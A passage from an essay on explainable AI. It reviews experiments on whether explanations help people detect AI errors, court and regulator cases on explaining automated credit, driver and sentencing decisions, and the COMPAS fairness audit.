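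The explanations may have slightly reduced the damage, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about 7 points. Jabbour told Medical Xpress (2023) that a clinician has to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. For instance, an image that highlights part of a lung does not show why that part would indicate pneumonia.

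The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review gives its highest rating for rigour to a study of 118 people in which counterfactuals scored higher than other explanations on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those measures do not show whether doctors catch more errors.

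### What the combined experiments show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 7,706 participants to compare people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone. The effect of the explanations, measured with Hedges' *g*, was 0.09. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of the people without them.

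Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The effect was −0.02 for counterfactuals and 0.11 for feature attributions, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant. By comparison, people who received both advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

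Other meta-analyses compare the performance of people and AI working together with that of each alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no detectable difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. They also found that the combination did worse than the better of the two, but this time people gained more from working with AI when it gave explanations.

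That finding may not mean that explanations helped people recognise wrong decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the gain over people working alone, and people could achieve it by accepting more advice from an AI that outperformed them. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

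People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) checked which of the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis told participants the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was +0.3, though its uncertainty range includes zero.

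Only 24 results fall into the group with both, and none of the studies varied the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback alone is also not enough. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve their results.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which might make over-reliance worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. They judged a language model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25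 cents for each correct judgement. The third column below is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Accuracy of their judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
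| A summary of that reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support the first conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so they got better at telling the two apart.

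Only explanations that gave arguments on both sides noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a drop from 53% to 47% could be chance.

In other recent experiments, explanations made people rely more on AI without making them better at detecting its errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI's predictions but did not make people's decisions more accurate. Fewer of the people who saw persuasive explanations outperformed the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would raise a 60% success rate to about 63.5%. But they increased agreement with the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the paper warns against concluding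 that they helped people recognise bad advice.

### When checking is easier than starting again

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people LSAT questions with an AI's answers. Those who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5%. The explanations made people more likely to agree with correct answers, and raised the share of wrong answers they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

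Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the LSAT, possibly because they wrote their explanations by hand and included a logical argument for each wrong answer. A language model defending a wrong answer may leave gaps that a careful reader can see. Bansal's explanations were also no more than two sentences long, and the comparison group knew how confident the AI was.

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text, which is often easier than solving the question from scratch. The same may be true of radiology reports, because a reader can look at any sentence in the report that an explanation refers to. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people without medical training classify such reports as normal or abnormal, and found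 that explanations improved their performance. By contrast, a physics student who cannot solve a problem may be unable to check the solution either.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three groups of people checking AI-generated answers against a document. One group had the full document, another had passages retrieved from it by a search tool, and a third had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages saved people from searching the document, but they still had to judge the answer themselves. They did about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanations also decided quickly, but they relied too much on the explanations instead of judging the answers themselves, and became less accurate.

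Similarly, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to Palod and colleagues' summary. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. This suggests that a link to the two missed payments in the applicant's file would help the loan officer more than a paragraph about why missed payments matter. The officer could open the file and notice that one of the payments belongs to a customer with a different date of birth.

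### When the reader is the affected person

All these experiments put people in the loan officer's position, deciding whether to accept advice about somebody or something else. A refused applicant has a reason to doubt the result and already knows their own payment history, somewhat like the people who priced the apartments before seeing the model. Both are good reasons to expect an applicant to spot a false entry more often than an official would, though they are not proof. Neither suggests that an applicant would be better at judging whether 8 points per missed payment is too many.

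*Designing for Contestation* (2021) observes that few papers on explainable AI had aimed to help people contest decisions. It mentions a study by Binns and colleagues that looked at how different styles of explanation affect people's sense of justice, but not at contesting itself.

People's sense that a decision was fair is a poor measure of whether they can contest it successfully, because a considerate letter may persuade someone to accept a wrongful refusal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that organisations could in theory design explanations to make people less likely to contest. It also doubts that counterfactuals contain enough information to contest a decision in court. A direct test would give people a mix of correct and wrong refusals, with and without explanations, and count how many of the wrong ones they got reversed.

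*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues on theoretical grounds that the usual explanations would get few decisions reversed. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that a bank would have approved someone almost identical to an applicant it refused. If both people deserve the same answer, one decision must be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

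Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That effect seems backwards, and the model's estimates are probably wrong for someone with similar data, but they may still be right for this applicant. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so the bank has little reason to change its decision.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

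- **Incorrect data.** The applicant proves that the record should show one missed payment, and the model approves the loan when someone enters the correct figure. For this, applicants need to know which data the bank used and to be able to try out corrected values.
- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating might produce earlier drafts of the essay.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank could have trained many models in the same way, and some of them would have approved the loan.

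Suppose the bank could choose from 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This calculation assumes that the applicant's data are correct, and it does not show which decision is right. But the applicant could use it to argue that the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which no explanation of the chosen model could reveal.

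On this account, explanations can show an applicant which entry to check, but the applicant has to prove the mistake with bank statements. The argument assumes that the bank will follow its own standards when an applicant presents such evidence. An applicant who objects to those standards needs a justification for them.

### Laboratories, benefits offices and courts

In the typical study that Berger and colleagues examined, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Bansal's participants spent around 17 seconds on a review and a minute on an LSAT question. A benefits office with a long queue of claims is probably the most like these studies of all the places where the law might rely on explanations, because its officials also make many quick decisions with a computer's advice in front of them.

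Officials, unlike most participants in these studies, know the rules and have done the job for years. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tend to benefit less from AI than other people, so results from crowdworkers may not apply to officials. AI errors may also be much rarer in an office. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal's study and half of the problems in Palod's. An official whose system is wrong in 2% of cases has less reason to keep looking for mistakes, and might over-rely on it even more than the participants did.

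Feedback is also hardest to get about wrong refusals, because a bank cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A benefits official may learn of a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result. If Berger and colleagues are right that people need feedback to use explanations well, officials will learn least about the errors that harm claimants.

Someone who hears an appeal is in a better position because they have both the reasons for the decision and the claimant's objections. These resemble the arguments for and against in Palod's experiment, except that the claimant may also bring new facts. The apartment experiments suggest a further safeguard, having the reviewer form a view of the file before seeing the score.

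Of the settings where explanations might be used, a court is the least like a laboratory. A judge may spend days on one case, hears lawyers who are paid to find faults in the other side's evidence, and can call on experts. Lawyers could expose flaws in an explanation that a hurried official would have accepted, though the results for clinicians suggest that professional training may not be enough. Experiments also need questions with known answers. Researchers can check whether an LSAT answer is correct, but not whether a deduction of 8 points is proportionate, so their results are little help in predicting how well explanations would help a judge decide that.

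## What courts and regulators have obtained from explanations

Court records show what happens when someone with a real grievance demands an explanation from an organisation reluctant to give one. They cannot show how often explanations help people, because most people never complain. Most such cases in Europe are recent. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions goes back to a French law of the late 1970s and an EU directive of 1995, but the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) found that courts and authorities rarely enforced it before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

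*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) surveys cases from across the EU. The disputes concern which decisions a person can have explained, what the explanation must contain, and how much the controller may withhold to protect other interests. A person may have to win on all three points before they can judge whether the explanation is useful.

### Who has to explain a credit score

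SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

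If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to ask, because the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's own law on scoring authorised such decisions.

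If the invented bank bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 50, the agency would have to explain the score of 42. OQ suspected errors in her record, so she needed to see it as much as she needed an explanation. The ruling established that she could ask the agency, but did not settle how much the agency had to tell her.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice considered the content of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data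 "equal weighting", and the Austrian court considered this too little information for her to understand the score.

That judgment was final, but the agency disclosed nothing more to CK. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already said enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The table applies the expert's list to the invented bank and compares the list with what the Court of Justice later held.

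| What the expert wanted disclosed | At the invented bank | What the Court of Justice held |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | An income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments | The person must be able to understand which data the company used, and can check that they are correct |
| The formula | 40 + 0.5 × income − 8 × missed payments | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and the company need not always disclose the full algorithm |
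| The value this person received for each factor | +18 for income, −16 for missed payments | The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" |
| The ranges within which different data count the same | None, since every euro of income counts | As for the value of each factor |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after, calculated by the same rule | Other applicants' scores | If the list contains trade secrets or other people's data, a court or authority decides how much to disclose |

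The expert included the list of scores so that CK could check the agency's account. Suppose the bank says that its formula gives a score of 42 to anyone with an income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments. If the list includes a customer with the same figures who scored 50, the bank's account is wrong. A customer could not detect this error from a description of the formula alone, however clear.

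CK had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false.

The CJEU held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data. The company must explain even a complex calculation, and sending a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues proposed. The invented bank could comply by writing that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval. It could probably send its formula as well, since most applicants could follow a sum with two inputs.

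A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judges gave CK part of what she wanted on accuracy. She can check her own data under the general right of access. If the agency gave the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she can see that profile too, and the agency must explain why the results differ. But the judgment does not entitle her to the expert's list of scores. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), which advised the Court in the case, had proposed that the information should let people verify its accuracy and its consistency with the rating, but the Court did not include this test in its formal answer.

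*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) concludes that people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This overstates the law, because a company that describes a procedure it did not apply has not explained the one "actually applied". But the conclusion is largely right about what CK can prove, since the company chooses and writes the explanation and has an interest in hiding its mistakes. Metikoš also expects companies to use the balancing of trade secrets to cause delay, because data protection authorities are already overworked. CK's case took more than five years from the final Austrian judgment to the ruling in Luxembourg.

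CK needed evidence of correct operation. She had two conflicting accounts of the same credit check, and a third account from the same agency could not show which was true. A stored copy of the profile that the agency sent to the operator could show this, especially if the agency had committed to it cryptographically at the time, as Kroll and colleagues suggest.

### What applicants have obtained since

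Twelve days after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about people's right to have credit scores explained (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In September 2025 it went further, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The complainant had applied online for an electricity contract. The authority also found that the agency had not disclosed the automated decision or its logic.

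In the same year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked.

The courts have been less generous. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), annulled a ruling in favour of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer can pay by invoice or in instalments, and they may refuse automatically. The lower court had thought it enough that the score could have affected him. The agency objected that the right to an explanation could not depend on whether it had "somehow, somewhere, sometime" contributed to an automated decision.

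The judges agreed that the right requires a particular decision about the person, not just a possible effect. The lower court had not established that the mail-order company made such a decision. This fits the wording of the GDPR, but it is hard on the applicant, who has to find out what happened inside another company before learning how the agency calculated the score.

A German court has dealt with the problem of proof more practically. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumes that a company that pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless someone proves otherwise. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, by contrast, required a finding about the individual case, even though companies buy the scores and treat them as decisive. The German presumption seems fairer, since the agency and its customers, not the applicant, have the evidence.

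In the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), a company added to its explanation during the proceedings and argued that this ended the dispute. The data protection authority replied that the longer explanation was still insufficient. The court said it could not determine whether the dispute was over without first deciding how much the law requires.

An accurate list of factors can be enough to reveal discrimination. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal examined a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's scoring used sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and the man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a 100,000-euro fine. The fault was clear from the explanation, without a technical test, because the lender used the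 forbidden characteristics directly, as the neural network in Wachter and colleagues' experiment used race.

### Drivers who lost their accounts

An automated decision can leave a driver who works through an app without income. A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam to find out how they matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the initial rulings, in March 2021, as the first time a court recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

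The drivers won much more on appeal in April 2023. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because a team in Kraków had investigated every case. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the court said Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. Edwards and Veale had feared that companies would avoid the law by adding a nominal human step, and this ruling shows that a court can examine what the humans actually did.

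*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses the three appeal rulings. The companies had to disclose the factors in their decisions and the weight of each "at aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The judges held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, since the companies could protect them by disclosing only part of the information.

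But the judges held that the right covers only solely automated decisions with significant effects, and one driver's request failed. Metikoš hoped that a broader reading, from a 2020 decision by Austria's data protection authority, would prevail. Austria's highest administrative court has since chosen the narrow reading too.

The drivers needed more than the factors and their weights. Suppose Uber tells a driver that unusual detours count heavily towards its fraud score. To answer the accusation, the driver needs to know which trips Uber means, and may need to prove that a road was blocked. The court therefore also ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the account closures, so that they could check its accuracy.

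Uber did not fully comply. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* gives the union's account of a hearing that October. Uber had told two drivers more about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. The court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros, or 4,000 euros for each of 146 days, and more for each further day of delay. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) adds that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient.

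These rulings were about information, so they did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud. Drivers in France also began by requesting data about the decisions affecting their work, with help from a Swiss group, PersonalData.io, but their case became much larger. In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case then went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

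In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and permanently removed some with low ratings, without a human assessing their cases. Uber told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that the fine was disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and had already ended the practices.

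The main finding depended on whether a person had looked at each case before the driver lost access, which the authority could establish from records without understanding the fraud score. The French case also supports Kaminski's view that individual rights can give regulators information, because requests by individual drivers eventually led to an investigation of the whole system. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

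### Notices that arrive without a request

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to respond within 30 days of a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Applicants don't have to prove that the decision was solely automated, and in most cases they don't have to ask for an explanation. The invented bank would have to give the missed payments as a reason, but it wouldn't have to disclose the 8-point deduction.

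In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, stated that these duties apply however complex a lender's model is. A lender that cannot identify its reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model for such decisions. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders may not pick the closest reason from a sample form if it does not reflect the real one. Both statements only interpret existing law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

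Selbst and Barocas warn that explanations of this kind can comply with the law but have limited practical use. Two lawful notices about the same refusal could give different principal reasons, depending on which group the applicant is compared with.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may do more to help applicants correct mistakes. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The applicant whose report lists somebody else's missed payment could then find the entry and have it corrected.

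There is good evidence that such checks find errors. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 Americans checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About one in five found an error that a credit agency then corrected, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category because the correction improved their score. The participants were checking records rather than reading explanations, and most applicants would have no researcher to help them. The study is therefore better evidence for giving applicants their data than for telling them the main reasons for a refusal.

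### Teachers who could not check their scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved. A software company, SAS, calculated these "value-added" scores with a statistical model that it kept secret even from the district. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. Their union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge considered whether this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

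The teachers' strongest complaint was that they could not check the scores. A data error or a fault in the program could make a score wrong, and the district did not verify the company's results. Correcting one teacher's score could also require recalculating others, because the model compared teachers with one another. The judge concluded that without the equations and source code, the scores would remain a "black box" that teachers could not challenge, and he allowed this claim to go to trial.

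A post-hoc explanation would not have resolved the complaint. Suppose a teacher learns that her score fell because her pupils' mathematics results improved by less than the model expected. That may describe the model accurately, but she still cannot tell whether the program matched the right pupils to her class or calculated the expected improvement correctly. She needs the data and the method so that an expert can repeat the calculation. The case was about evidence that the system worked correctly, although the missing evidence was information about how it worked.

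The teachers also argued that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. This was a demand for justification, and the judge rejected it. American constitutional law requires only a rational connection between such a policy and a legitimate aim, and the district could reasonably think that pupils' progress was related to good teaching. This weak test may do very little to help people who object to a rule itself.

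The case settled later in 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify the scores. The teachers won this change because the district could not show that the scores were right, although no teacher had received a usable explanation of her score.

### A sentence informed by a secret score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a different result on a similar complaint a year earlier. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included his scores from COMPAS, the secret program for predicting re-arrest, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

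In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the company would not reveal how it weighted his answers to a questionnaire. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by statistics about groups and took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the information behind the scores because it came from public records and his own answers.

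This is the same limited check that would reveal the false entry in the bank's record. It would not show whether COMPAS had combined correct answers wrongly, or whether it predicted re-arrest well for people in Wisconsin. Settling those points required evidence that the program worked correctly. The court recognised that some of this evidence was missing, and it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret, that the scores described groups, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it treated minority defendants fairly.

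A warning like this is a weak substitute for the missing evidence because it is the same in every case. It doesn't help a judge tell whose score is likely to be wrong or how much to discount it. The notes in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, pointed out specific apartments that were unusual.

Answering the objections about groups and sex required a justification. The court accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so including it made the predictions more accurate. But accuracy alone does not settle whether a man should face a longer sentence because of how other men behave. The court dealt with this concern mainly by barring judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in a sentence.

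That restriction largely explains why Loomis lost while the Houston teachers obtained a settlement. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of a score, whereas the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. The court relied partly on the sentencing judge's statement, made at a later hearing after Loomis challenged the sentence, that the sentence would have been the same without the score. American courts treat such late reasons as suspect, though, when they come from a public agency.

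## Whether tests and audits can do the work of explanations

The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis could not know whether their scores were right, and a post-hoc explanation would not have helped them find out. Perhaps the law should therefore require proof that a system works instead of explanations of its decisions.

### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think that testing a system should be enough, even without an explanation of its decisions. Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019, and *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) responds to him and others. Patients benefited from aspirin for most of a century before doctors knew how it worked, and they benefit from lithium although nobody is sure why it steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that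 this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where doctors understand the causes of disease poorly, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients.

The argument holds only if the system is tested on the exact task it will perform. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk may have correctly predicted who would die under the hospital's usual care, which included rapid treatment for asthma. Its accuracy was not evidence that those patients could do without that treatment.

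The argument is weaker for lending than for medicine. A patient and a doctor both want the correct diagnosis, so accuracy serves them both. A bank wants to avoid defaults and may lose little by refusing some people who would have repaid.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A father asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but he doesn't need a reason for her dancing. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks such software should be judged on accuracy alone, because when it misses a cardiac arrest, the operator is no worse off than without it. But operators could do worse if they come to rely on the software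 and listen less carefully.

Refusing a loan is a decision that does need an explanation, so Robbins would not let machine learning make it. An explanation helps only if somebody already knows which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins argues that anyone who knows that could write the rule by hand. But the invented bank's staff may agree that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations and still not know whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 4 points or 8. Machine learning can help them decide by learning from repayment records.

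### When an accurate system does not produce accurate decisions

In reply, Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision with the system's help, so an accurate system does little to guarantee good outcomes. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answer.

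People can also trust a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each candidate.

These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement, but blames the methods, arguing that people who receive these explanations are no better at predicting what the system will do and so have not really understood it. Better explanations might work. In a study with reasoning puzzles, people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and went on relying on it after its answers got worse. Other experiments with language models have instead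 found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Researchers discovered the problem with the recruiters by counting how many decisions people got right with the system's help. So Buijsman's evidence also supports testing, provided the test covers the whole procedure. A bank that wants to know whether its lending is accurate should check both the score and what its loan officers decide after seeing it.

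Buijsman's other argument is about mistakes discovered later. People need to see the data to dispute the facts, but if they accept the facts and dispute the reasoning, they need to know what the reasoning was. Publishing a system's goals and error rates lets people object to the system as a whole, but gives them little basis for objecting to a single decision, which may be wrong even if the system is acceptable overall.

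Since today's explanations don't meet this need, Buijsman would use AI only to approve cases and have people decide the rest. One health insurer automatically pays claims that its system scores highly and sends the others to employees, who assess them without the AI's help. An employee can therefore give reasons for every rejection. The bank could likewise approve everyone who scores 50 or more and send the other files, without their scores, to a loan officer.

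The officer would still know that each of these applicants had scored below 50, because the officer would receive only their files. Mixing in some high-scoring files would help. The officer's decisions would need testing too, since people can be less accurate than the model. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still gives better results after all this, the argument from outcomes provides no reason to reject it.

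### What ProPublica counted

Journalists at ProPublica carried out the best-known audit of a decision system. In 2016 they obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the scores with court and jail records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted every score above "low" as a prediction of higher risk. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

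| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored as higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored as low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored as higher risk, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. No explanation of one defendant's score could have revealed this disparity. A Black defendant and a white defendant might both have learned that age and earlier arrests raised their scores.

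Rudin criticizes a different part of ProPublica's work, a statistical model that estimated how much race affected the scores. The counts in the table don't depend on that model, but they do require correct records, and ProPublica had the same difficulty as the invented bank. It matched people by name and date of birth, and in a random sample of 400 cases it found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

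The audit also contained a larger error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data set included too many people who had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the first two rows of the table, but it affects the third. Outsiders could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

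Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered with the figures in the third row. In both groups, roughly six in ten people who received a higher-risk score were arrested again. COMPAS was therefore fair by the standard called predictive parity, which requires a score to mean about the same thing for each group. ProPublica's standard was that people who would not reoffend should face the same risk of a wrong score whatever their race.

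Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score can't generally meet both standards. For any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders with a low score. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffend. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but *p* differs, FPR must also differ.

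In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 400 will. The score marks 60% of the reoffenders in each group as higher risk, and 60% of the people it marks as higher risk do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders marked as higher risk | 300 of 500 | 240 of 400 |
| Everyone marked as higher risk | 500 | 400 |
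| Non-reoffenders marked as higher risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

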